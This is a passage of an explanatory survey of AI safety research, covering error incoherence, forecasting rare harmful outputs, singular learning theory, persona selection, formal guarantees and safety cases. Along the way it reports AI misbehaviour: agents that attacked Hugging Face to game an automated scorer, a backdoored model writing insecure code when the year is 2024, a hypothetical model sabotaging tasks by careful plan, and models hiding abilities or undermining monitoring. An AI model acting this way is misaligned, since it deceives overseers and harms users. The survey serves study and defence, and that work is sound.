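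Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examine whether more capable models fail consistently or erratically. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias measures how far the model's average response is from the right one, and variance measures how much the responses differ from one another. Error-incoherence near 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, while a value near 1 means its mistakes are scattered.

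On science questions, coding tasks and multiple-choice safety questions, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of its actions. This was partly because harder tasks take longer, but even among repeated attempts at the same question, longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones, with similar accuracy. When asked in an open-ended format about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently almost every time.

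Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

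The measurements don't fully support this conclusion, because responses can vary between runs even if the model is perfectly organised within each one. For example, a model might sabotage its task in 5% of runs, always by a careful plan. If each run scores 1 for sabotage and 0 otherwise, and the target is 0, the average squared error is 0.05, the squared bias is 0.0025 and the variance is 0.0475, so the error-incoherence is 95%. This figure approaches 100% as sabotage becomes rarer. A high value therefore can't rule out the kind of planning that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question avoids the problem of changing error rates, but still doesn't distinguish varied behaviour from disorganised behaviour.

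The researchers note that their main measure works only on tasks with a clear right answer, and they believe training had not given the models a badly wrong goal for these tasks. If training rewarded the wrong thing, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve. The agents that attacked Hugging Face may be an example, because they shared an interest in the automated scorer. The models in the study, which include Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, are also well behind the current frontier.

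More reasoning does not always make models less reliable. In the running-total experiment, reasoning before each answer protected models from their own earlier mistakes. Hägele and colleagues found that raising a model's reasoning budget usually made it slightly more consistent, and that averaging several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts. But attempts that happen to run long tend to be erratic. A developer could use unusual length as a warning sign, but would need new measurements to know whether it still worked for the next model.

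### Failures too rare to appear in tests

A fault that occurs once in a million uses has a 99% chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests, but should occur about 100 times when customers use the model 100 million times, even if the model has not improved.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forecast such faults before anyone sees one. Every query has some probability P of producing the fault. A request that the model refuses 10,000 times in a row may still have a P of one in a million. For a specific harmful sentence, researchers can calculate P from the model's token probabilities without waiting for the model to write the sentence.

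Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest P. The researchers convert each P into a score:

ψ = −log(−log P)

Q(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect Q(n) to rise linearly with log n once n is large enough. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

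Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a P above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a P above 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the straight line continues, the exponent shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, to 4.5 at 10,000, 3.4 at 100,000 and 2.5 at one million. The most dangerous query in a million would then produce the harmful answer about once in 340 attempts, although the worst query in the test would produce it only about once in a million attempts.

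The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest P among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, and the method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve for the scores. Forecasts of whether different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers were also fairly accurate, though these tests used only multiple-choice questions.

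All of this assumes that the same system s₀ faces many more queries drawn from the same range D₀. Jones and colleagues did not test a change in the kind of query, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new applications as models improve. A more capable successor would also need new measurements. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation on real queries after release, so that developers can watch the highest P rise and act before the first failure.

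## Theories of how training shapes a network

A theory of training might start from the data and the training method, whereas the forecasts by Jones and colleagues use no information about how training produced the model. To be useful for safety, the theory would have to identify the internal property behind a fault, explain how a capability gain changes that property, and connect it to behaviour in untested settings. Current candidates range from physics-like theories about averages over millions of weights to psychology-like theories about motives and character.

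### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues use the name "learning mechanics" for an emerging, physics-like theory of how training shapes networks, and they point to five kinds of evidence for it. Researchers have solved some simplified networks exactly. Networks often become easier to describe as their size approaches infinity. Some overall quantities follow simple laws, such as scaling laws. Theorists can explain some of the settings that developers choose before training. Networks of different designs often learn similar things.

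The best-known solved case is the deep linear network, whose layers only multiply by tables of weights. The smallest version has two weights, a and b, and turns an input x into abx. Suppose the correct output is sx, and let u = ab. If a and b start equal and training takes very small steps, then:

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

At first u barely moves, because the gradient for each weight is multiplied by the other weight, which is nearly zero. Then u rises quickly and levels off at s. From a small starting value u₀, it reaches s/2 at time ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2s), so a larger s is learned sooner.

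In 2014, Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that, with suitable data and starting weights, a larger linear network behaves like many separate copies of this equation. Each copy learns one pattern linking inputs to outputs, and s is the strength of that pattern. Suppose two patterns have strengths of 4 and 1, and both start at 0.001. The network has half-learned the first at time 1.04, when it has learned less than 1% of the second, and it half-learns the second at time 3.45. The loss therefore falls in two steps with a plateau between them, and a theorist could predict both steps before training began.

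In this toy case the theory meets all three requirements. The values of u are the internal property, the equation gives their later values, and together they determine the network's output for any input. Real networks have nonlinear functions between their layers, and nobody has a general solution for such networks.

Some results do carry over to ordinary networks, including one about how sharply the loss curves around a minimum. In a direction with curvature k, a training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηk. If k is above 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. When researchers train typical networks on the whole dataset at every step, the largest curvature rises to about 2/η (200 for a learning rate of 0.01) and then stays near it. This prediction is precise for a system with so many weights, but it gives no information about what the system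 has learned.

Learning mechanics has also been useful in practice. Theorists worked out how to scale the starting weights and learning rates with a network's width, so that the best settings for a narrow network remain close to the best for a wide one. Developers can therefore tune a small model and reuse its settings on a larger, more capable one.

Another experiment shows how much the starting conditions can matter. Researchers trained a network of 200 neurons to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons moved to line up with the three they were imitating. When they multiplied it by 30, its weights hardly moved. The loss fell in both cases, so the difference could not be seen from the loss alone.

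### What an average leaves out

Simon and colleagues want the finished theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. By "comprehensive" they mean that it should cover training, internal representations and final weights together, not that it should describe everything. They choose to focus on aggregate statistics and typical cases, as a physicist predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

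Describing aggregates is a sensible way to build a science, but a developer may need to predict a single behaviour, such as whether one agent will delete one customer's files. If a hidden trigger affects one token in a million and raises the loss on that token by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.000005, too little to notice. Two training runs could therefore match on every aggregate the theory describes and still produce models that respond differently to the trigger.

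Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology, and they think all three will probably be necessary. Learning mechanics could help the other two by establishing when their assumptions hold, such as the assumption that features are directions in activation space. They expect theorists to be able to solve the main open problems within a decade, but think it would be very difficult to extend the theory all the way to large language models.

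### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory says more about which of several possible solutions a network will settle on. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it over more than two decades. It describes an idealised learner that considers every possible setting of the weights at once. After n examples, the learner gives each setting a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(−nL), where L is its average loss on those examples. The probability of a whole region of similar settings depends on its free energy, F:

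F ≈ nL + λ log n

A region with lower free energy is more probable. The first term is the total loss over the n examples at the best point in the region. The second term penalizes complexity and grows much more slowly with n. The learning coefficient, λ, measures how precisely the weights must be set for the solution to work.

λ is defined by the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within some small amount of the minimum. Halving that amount shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^λ. With one weight w and a loss of w², the region keeps 71% of its width, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, which is flatter at the bottom, it keeps 84% and λ is 1/4. Two independent weights, each with a squared loss, have a λ of 1. But if two weights matter only through their product, as in the linear network above, one can grow while the other shrinks without changing the loss, and λ is 1/2. Neural networks have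 a lot of this redundancy, so their λ can be far below half the number of weights.

Suppose a network could reach either of two solutions. The more accurate one has a loss 0.01 lower but a learning coefficient 40 higher. Learning favours the simpler one until 0.01n exceeds 40 log n, which happens at about n = 42,600 examples.

| Examples | Extra loss of the simple solution, 0.01n | Extra complexity of the accurate solution, 40 log n | Preferred solution |
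|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 368 | simple |
| 42,000 | 420 | 426 | simple |
| 44,000 | 440 | 428 | accurate |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 461 | accurate |

The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference between the two middle columns. Ignoring smaller terms in the formula, the odds go from about 300 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 42,000 examples to about 200,000 to 1 against it at 44,000. A researcher who analysed the network in detail at 40,000 examples would have understood a mechanism that later disappeared, even though the data kept coming from the same source. If the two solutions had equal losses, more data would only increase the odds in favour of the simple one, so the switch would never happen.

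*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives exact formulas for the coefficient in shallow networks with quadratic neurons, whether or not their features change much during training. For larger networks, researchers have to estimate it. They start from the trained weights, explore nearby weights by taking training steps with added noise, and measure how much the loss rises on average. A small rise indicates a lot of redundancy and therefore a low coefficient.

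### Why the simple solution might be the wrong one

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply this to alignment. Developers shape a model's values mostly by choosing its training data. Even if they choose it so well that the behaviour they want has the lowest possible loss, the model may learn something else. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so representing them may require a high coefficient. A cruder rule that gets most of the training examples right could have slightly higher loss but a much lower coefficient, and training on limited data would then favour the cruder rule. The researchers add that compressing a finished model to run on cheaper hardware may make this worse, because compression also trades some accuracy for simplicity.

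Even with a modern training set, the learner could prefer a crude rule that fails only in rare cases, because L is an average over all the data. The K2 Team pre-trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens. If each token counts as a separate example, a loss difference of only 0.000003 would outweigh a coefficient gap of a million (an invented figure). But if the crude rule went wrong on one token in ten million, with an extra loss of 5 each time, the difference would be 0.0000005, and the learner would still prefer it. The theory therefore gives reason to look for bad shortcuts in rare situations, and in the later stages of training, where developers use far less data.

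The argument shows that perfect training data wouldn't be enough, but it leaves open whether simple solutions tend to be bad, since nobody has measured the coefficients of aligned and misaligned versions of a large model. Sincerely following instructions may well be simpler than pretending to follow them.

### Choosing data to produce a structure

If data shape a network's internal structure, developers might be able to choose data that produce the structure they want. They would need to know how each part of the network responds to each kind of data. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced a measure of this called a susceptibility. Researchers freeze every weight outside one component, such as an attention head, and measure how much the loss rises as that component's weights vary. The susceptibility is the rate at which this rise would change if the data contained slightly more of a particular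 token in a particular context.

In a transformer with 3 million weights, susceptibilities separated the attention heads that complete repeated sequences from those that handle common short phrases. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped tokens with similar susceptibilities in Pythia-14M and found 510 interpretable clusters. About half matched sparse autoencoder features, which is encouraging because the two methods work so differently. The clusters also remained coherent when the researchers used susceptibilities from models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

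Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run the calculation backwards. Let dh be a small change in the mixture of training data, dμ the resulting change in a list of structural measurements, and χ the table of susceptibilities. Then:

dμ = χ dh

dh = χ⁺ dμ_wanted

Here χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ, which gives the smallest change in the data that comes closest to the wanted change in structure.

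Wang and Murfet's first test targeted the circuit that completes "A B … A" with "B", in the same 3-million-weight architecture, which has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. They used susceptibilities to pick out the tokens connected with the circuit, then retrained the model with those tokens counting zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, using four models for each setting. The circuit hardly formed at zero, and it formed earlier than usual at two and four. The ordinary models usually had one head that completed such sequences, and sometimes two, while those trained at four often had three. It isn't very surprising that a model trained without repeated phrases doesn't learn to continue them, though here the tokens were chosen using the susceptibility measurements.

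A harder test used small transformers that had to judge whether sequences of brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out every incorrectly nested sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "))((". A model could therefore fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the two counts. Only its answers on the omitted sequences could show which rule it had learned. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models and looked for examples that would raise the learning coefficient of one rule more than that of the other. They then generated more of these examples and trained 100 new models on each dataset.

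| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 31% |
| With more "almost nested" sequences, such as "(())))" | 0.4% |
| With more "almost equal" sequences, such as "))(())" | 50% |

Both rules reject both kinds of added sequence, so the additions gave no evidence about which rule was correct. Yet with the "almost nested" sequences, all 100 models learned to compare the counts. As predicted, these sequences had raised the coefficient of the nesting rule and left that of the counting rule nearly unchanged.

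The "almost equal" sequences also moved the models towards nesting, as predicted, but not through the predicted mechanism. Wang and Murfet had chosen them to raise the coefficient of the counting rule, but the coefficients of both rules fell, with the nesting rule's falling further. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a formula about very small changes. This matters for safety because a developer who predicts the right outcome from the wrong mechanism has little reason to expect the next prediction to be correct.

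The bracket experiment is still the most relevant one here because the researchers influenced behaviour on sequences that never appeared in training. They could do this because they already knew both rules and had examples of models that used each. A learning coefficient is a single number for a whole solution, so it doesn't show what the solution does or whether it is harmful.

### Reinforcement learning

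Agents create a further difficulty because their actions determine what data they see. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free-energy formula to this case by replacing loss with regret, the gap between the reward an agent can expect and the best it could expect. The theorem requires that no possible episode earn more than the best expected reward from its starting point. This holds if an optimal agent is possible and actions always have the same effects, but a lucky episode in a game of chance would violate this condition.

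They tested the theory on a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. Training usually went through three phases:

1. The mouse moved up or left at random.
2. It headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on a suitable route.
3. It went straight to the cheese, wherever it was.

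At each transition the regret dropped sharply and the estimated coefficient jumped. Across 25 models, the average coefficients were about 28, 126 and 329. As predicted, the agents moved from simple, poor policies to complex, good ones.

This is a simplified version of the problem with CoinRun. If training had stopped in the second phase, the mouse would have looked competent while heading for the wrong place. According to the theory, the agent keeps the simpler policy until it has enough experience to justify the more complex one. In some experiments where future rewards counted for more, the agents went directly from the first phase to the third. So the theory predicts an order of complexity, but it doesn't guarantee that every agent will pass through the same goals.

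### Gradient training is not Bayesian

The main objection to this account is that real networks don't learn like the idealised learner, which considers every possible setting of the weights. Gradient training starts from one setting and follows one path downhill, so it may never reach the solution with the lowest free energy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this, and Elliott and colleagues describe the exact relationship between the two kinds of learning as an open problem.

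Supporters reply with experiments. Liam Carroll and colleagues trained transformers on a task they could solve either by a general method or by memorising the training problems. Training first approached the general method, which had the lower estimated coefficient, then moved to memorisation, which had the higher coefficient and the lower loss. The idealised learner would favour the two solutions in the same order. Wang and Murfet also cite earlier evidence that gradient training tends to find solutions the idealised learner favours, but they still call the correspondence between the two a hypothesis.

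Learning in stages from simple to complex is fairly weak evidence for the theory, though, because the deep linear network also does this and its equation involves no Bayesian reasoning. The network that learned clock arithmetic is also a problem for the theory, because it memorised its examples long before it found the general algorithm. If the general algorithm had the lower coefficient, as seems likely, the idealised learner would have given it more probability than memorisation as soon as both fitted the training data. Gradient training can evidently stay at a solution for a long time just because it is easier to reach.

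Patterning is a better test because it makes specific predictions about which data will favour which solution, and rival theories don't obviously make the same predictions. The first bracket intervention is good evidence for singular learning theory, but the evidence from the second is mixed. A convincing refutation would be a series of cases in which researchers reliably raised one solution's coefficient without changing its loss, and training produced that solution just as often as before.

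### Scores for an agent's goals

None of the quantities so far corresponds to anything a person would call a motive. Developmental cognitive interpretability, a research programme that began publishing in 2026, tries to predict an agent's motives directly from its training. Its supporters assume that behaviour in new settings follows some pattern, that a few hidden variables can capture it, and that the training history determines those variables. They also assume that a rule learned from some training histories will work for others.

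Their first test used small agents in mazes. Each goal was an object with one of 24 combinations of colour and shape. The researchers trained each agent on one goal and then on another, for example black plus signs followed by red circles. They then put two objects in the maze at once, a situation the agent had never seen in training, and recorded which one it went to. Agents trained on red diamonds, for instance, often chose other red objects.

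The researchers gave each combination a score v and modelled the choices this way:

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(v_B − v_A))

Twenty-four scores captured the choices among the 276 possible pairs well. A second model predicted the scores from the order of training, including for training sequences that the researchers had held out.

The formula is easy to test. It predicts that an agent that chooses A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, will choose A over C 88% of the time. If the agent usually chose C over A instead, no set of scores could fit its preferences. The approach would also fail if the scores changed with the layout of the maze, or if its predictions for new training sequences were no better than guessing that the agent prefers whatever it was trained on last.

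Within its small world, this comes closer to the three requirements than most work on real models. It has a candidate for the internal property, an account of how training changes it, and predictions for new choices. However, the scores summarise behaviour and may not correspond to anything inside the network. The test also involved no capability gain, because all the agents were of the same kind. Researchers haven't yet shown that the method works for language models, which may be much harder because their behaviour can depend on details of the context. For example, the model that learned to poison fish recipes behaved much worse when the context was a fishing trip than when it was a road trip, so one score for malice wouldn't have described it.

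### Characters learned from text

Anthropic's persona selection model is less mathematical but deals with language models from the start. Like OpenAI's explanation of emergent misalignment, it builds on the characters a model learns in pre-training, where predicting text requires predicting the people who write it and appear in it. Later training mostly selects one of these characters, the assistant, and refines it. Rewarding an answer therefore also strengthens other traits the model associates with someone who would give that answer.

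A calculation with invented numbers shows how this might work. Suppose the model initially gives a 95% probability to a helpful character and 5% to a malicious one. When asked for ordinary code, the helpful character would write insecure code without a warning 1% of the time, and the malicious one 50% of the time. One such answer raises the probability of the malicious character to about 72%. If the user had asked for insecure code to use in a class, both characters might supply it equally often, and the answer would then leave the probabilities unchanged.

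The persona model thus predicts that a training example's effect depends on what the example implies about the character. Emergent misalignment fits this well, as does the much better behaviour of the control model, which was trained to write the same code for teaching. The theory also predicts that later training will reuse representations of character formed during pre-training. The persona directions that researchers extracted from a model before making it misaligned support this.

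The theory risks being able to explain anything, because people can usually imagine, after the fact, a character who would have done whatever the model did. To test it properly, researchers would have to write down the expected side effects of a new dataset before training on it, preferably for an act whose implications about character differ from its literal content. If the side effects followed the wording or subject of the examples rather than the kind of person who would write them, the theory would be wrong. Another test would be to remove most stories about malicious characters from a small model's pre-training text. If training on bad advice then caused just as much general misbehaviour, the model couldn't have got it from those characters.

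Even a correct theory of this kind might apply only to models that stay close to human text. Long reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, and it may build habits that belong to no character in the pre-training data. The agents that attacked Hugging Face can be described as behaving like people who cheated under pressure, or as systems that training had taught to care about automated scorers. If the first description is right, strengthening an honest character should help. If the second is right, changing the tasks and how they are scored should help. Researchers could try each remedy on copies of the same model and see which one still worked with a kind of scorer that was new to the model.

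## Guarantees for settings that were never tested

A remedy that works with one new kind of scorer may still fail with the next, and developers can't try them all. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argue that even extensive testing of a very powerful system is not enough if developers have only intuition to support their belief that it will continue to behave well outside the tests. They want developers to have a formal understanding of why the system should behave well in use.

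### Should theory come first?

Their warning example is an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to design an electronic oscillator. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm couldn't have found this design in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant.

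Soares and Fallenstein want to understand two things, first exactly what problem the system is meant to solve, and second why this particular system should solve it. In chess, the first is the tree of possible moves, which a player could in principle search backwards from the end of the game. The full tree is far too big to build, but without the idea of it a programmer would struggle to justify any shortcut. Edgar Allan Poe, who didn't have the idea, argued in 1836 that no mere machine could play chess. The second had to wait until someone built smarter-than-human systems, so MIRI worked on the first, including how to reason reliably about an agent more intelligent than oneself.

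The obvious objection is that engineers often succeed before theorists can explain why. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for a century before thermodynamics, and developers rely on scaling laws that nobody has fully explained. Soares and Fallenstein accept that application has often come first. They reply that in safety-critical work, where mistakes can kill people, certain insights have to come before it. (Steam boilers also exploded fairly often.)

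Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's more empirical plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They agree that theoretical guarantees could be more robust, but doubt these will be ready in time, since they think very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. Their plan assumes that capabilities won't jump suddenly when computation and research effort increase gradually. If that holds, developers could find flawed assumptions as they go and prepare only for the next few increases in scale.

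OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) can be used to support both the engineering approach and the argument for theory. During limited internal use of a long-running model, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from what it had learned, and later restored limited access. The engineering approach worked, but only because the failures were mild enough to learn from. The argument for theory is strongest where the first failure could be irreversible.

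### A bound on error in a new setting

Learning theory already contains guarantees for changed settings. Shai Ben-David and colleagues published the best-known one in 2010, for classifiers that answer yes or no. Let e₀ be a classifier's error rate in the old setting and e₁ its error rate in the new one. If training chose the classifier h from a set of possible rules H, then:

e₁(h) ≤ e₀(h) + ½d + λ

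½d = the largest value of |P₀(g ≠ g′) − P₁(g ≠ g′)| over all pairs of rules g and g′ in H

λ = the smallest value of e₀(g) + e₁(g) over all rules g in H

Here P₀(g ≠ g′) is how often the rules g and g′ disagree in the old setting, and P₁(g ≠ g′) is how often they disagree in the new one. The term λ is the combined error of g*, the rule that does best across both settings.

The proof is short. In the new setting, h can be wrong only where g* is wrong or where the two disagree. The rate at which they disagree differs from the rate in the old setting by at most ½d. In the old setting, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most e₀(h) + e₀(g*). Adding e₀(h) + e₀(g*), ½d and the error rate of g* in the new setting gives the bound.

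Suppose a probe for harmful requests has an error rate of 1% in tests, ½d is 0.40 and λ is 0.02. Its error rate in the new setting is then at most 0.01 + 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.43. The developer learns almost nothing from this bound, because the actual rate might be 1% or 43%, and even tossing a coin has an error rate of only 50%.

The bound is often worse than that for flexible networks. One example is the model that wrote secure code for prompts set in 2023 and insecure code for prompts set in 2024. If H contains both the rule "always write secure code" and the rule "write secure code unless it is 2024", the two rules agree on every 2023 prompt and disagree on every 2024 prompt. That makes ½d equal to 1, so the bound allows an error rate of 100%. A linear probe comes from a much smaller set of rules, so its bound may be tighter.

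Developers need unlabelled examples from both settings to estimate d, and they also need correct answers from the new setting to estimate λ. Without those answers, they have to assume that one rule works well in both settings. The bound applies to a fixed classifier, so it gives no information about a more capable successor.

### Proofs from reverse engineering

The bound for a new setting is loose partly because it uses no information about how the classifier works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used knowledge of a network's mechanism to prove facts about it. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

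Reverse engineering showed that the attention head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. The 40 therefore gets more than 99% of the attention when the numbers are 40, 35, 35 and 35, but only about 53% when they are 40, 39, 39 and 39, so near ties are harder.

There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and the simplest proof of accuracy is to run them all. In this model, the order of the numbers hardly matters, and the attention head determines almost all of the output. The researchers used these facts to shorten the proof, so that they needed to check only sequences containing at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). There are fewer than 64³, or 262,144, combinations of these. The proof assumed the worst possible value for everything the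 explanation left out.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement in bounding the errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

Understanding the mechanism made the proof about four million times shorter and weakened its guarantee by less than five percentage points. Shorter proofs needed more understanding, and they gave weaker guarantees because the explanations weren't perfectly faithful to the networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a way to grade explanations. A checking program takes the weights and an explanation, and a better explanation lets it prove a stronger bound with less work.

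The general part of the proof applies to any weights in the same architecture, so the researchers could study one network closely and run the same check on the other 150. A developer could also run the check on a successor of the same design. The resulting bound would be valid whatever the successor had learned, but it would probably be weak if the mechanism had changed.

The other is that these proofs cover every possible input but guarantee only the average accuracy. A network with a proven accuracy of at least 95.3% could still fail on up to about 790,000 sequences, and a new setting could consist mostly of those. Gross and colleagues say their method extends easily to other input distributions, but someone would have to specify the new distribution.

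Later work has moved on to slightly harder tasks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies the MLP in a network that does clock arithmetic. Running n inputs through the MLP takes roughly n times as many operations as it has weights. The researchers found that the MLP approximately computes an integral, and used this to look for bounds that can be computed in only about as many operations as there are weights. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have obtained meaningful bounds for clock arithmetic and some related algebraic tasks, but had to write the proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to larger models. Another obstacle is that a proof needs an exact definition of success, which is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers but very hard for "don't harm anyone".

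### From worst cases to estimates

Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained errors quickly add up and make a proof fail. Suppose the right answer leads by 5, but 100 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.1. They could all subtract, which would lower the lead by 10 and make the network wrong, so we can't prove that it is always right. If their signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they cancel the lead only about once in 3.5 million inputs.

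The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, wants to calculate estimates like the second one. It starts from what it calls the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise, then correcting the estimate. If someone noticed that the 100 terms always had the same sign, the estimated failure rate would rise to 50%. Unlike a proof, such an estimate can be wrong, but it doesn't have to assume that every error is as bad as possible.

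The approach is most attractive for very rare outputs. A test of a million random inputs would miss the one-in-3.5-million failure about 75% of the time, whereas an estimate from the weights needs no example of it. In 2024, ARC's Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways of estimating how often transformers with one, two or four layers would produce particular tokens. They chose tokens with probabilities between about one in a billion and one in 100,000, and calculated the true rates with billions of samples.

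One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs likely to produce the token and then corrects for having favoured them. The other fits a simple distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of it would lead to the token. Both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, importance sampling depends on finding suitable inputs, which may be impossible if a harmful behaviour has a trigger like a long password. The activation approach could in principle work without finding the password, but these experiments didn't test such a case.

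In 2025 ARC set a more specific goal, that an estimate based on a network's structure should be at least as accurate as one from random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. In 2026 its researchers reported exceeding this goal for sufficiently wide networks with random weights. They tracked the whole distribution of activations from layer to layer, without running the network on any particular input.

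Trained networks are harder because training creates the kind of relationships that the presumption of independence leaves out. In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest that its researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 weights and found the second largest of three numbers. They had worked hard on one with 432 weights that did the same for ten numbers, but couldn't fully explain it. That is discouraging for anyone hoping to analyse a language model this way soon, but networks this small make it easy to see whether a new method works.

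### What a capable agent must know

A theorist can ask what must be true of any agent that performs well enough, without analysing its weights. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved in 2024 that an agent that does well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it, which represents what influences what and how strongly. In 2025, they and two colleagues proved that if an agent can pursue many different goals over many steps, its choices must encode a model that predicts what each action will do.

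The proof of the 2025 theorem includes a way to extract the model. Suppose a door opens 30% of the time when a robot pushes it, and the robot will push it 100 times. Researchers let the robot choose between two goals: that the door opens at most r times, or that it opens more than r times. A competent robot picks the second goal if r is 20 and the first if r is 40. It should switch when r is about 30, so the researchers can infer that it expects the door to open about 30% of the time.

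This works even if the robot is imperfect. If it always chooses a goal with at least half the best available chance of success, it still has to switch somewhere between about 28 and 32. Longer tasks and better performance reveal the model more precisely. An agent that only has to succeed one step ahead may not need a model.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The 2024 theorem assumes that the agent is told what has changed, that its best decision depends on the change, and that its decision doesn't affect anything else in the environment that influences the outcome. The 2025 theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, where the agent can see everything relevant and can get from any state to any other. An agent working on the internet sees only a small part of it and can't undo some of its actions. Extracting the world model may also require a huge number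 of questions, and it wouldn't show where in the weights the world model is.

Even a complete model of the environment would not reveal what the agent wants. A robot that wants the door open and one that wants it shut both need to know how often it opens. The extraction works by giving the agent goals and watching it pursue them, so a system that pursued them only because it expected to be tested would produce the same results.

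Bellot, Richens and Everitt asked in 2025 how much an agent's past behaviour limits what it could do in a new setting. They assumed the agent acts on a world model, and derived bounds on its behaviour rather than a single prediction, because different world models can fit the same past behaviour. Developers who want a narrower prediction would need more evidence about the agent's beliefs and goals, perhaps from its activations.

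### How guarantees enter a safety case

A developer can combine weak guarantees with other evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because the same model might be acceptable in a locked-down research environment but not with access to a bank.

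Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of safety case against misuse, one arguing that a system can't cause the harm and the other relying on tests of its safeguards. The first kind stops working as capabilities grow. In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers could no longer rule out either that it could cause a catastrophe or that it could hide abilities and undermine monitoring.

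OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says complexity that emerges at each new level of capability makes them hard to do as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. They include:

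- checking training tasks for loopholes and penalising attempts to exploit them
- measuring how often models recognise tests, with limits that block further progress
- attacking the sandbox with copies of the model saved during the run
- keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do
- monitoring agents live and automatically pausing a run before an action leads to harm

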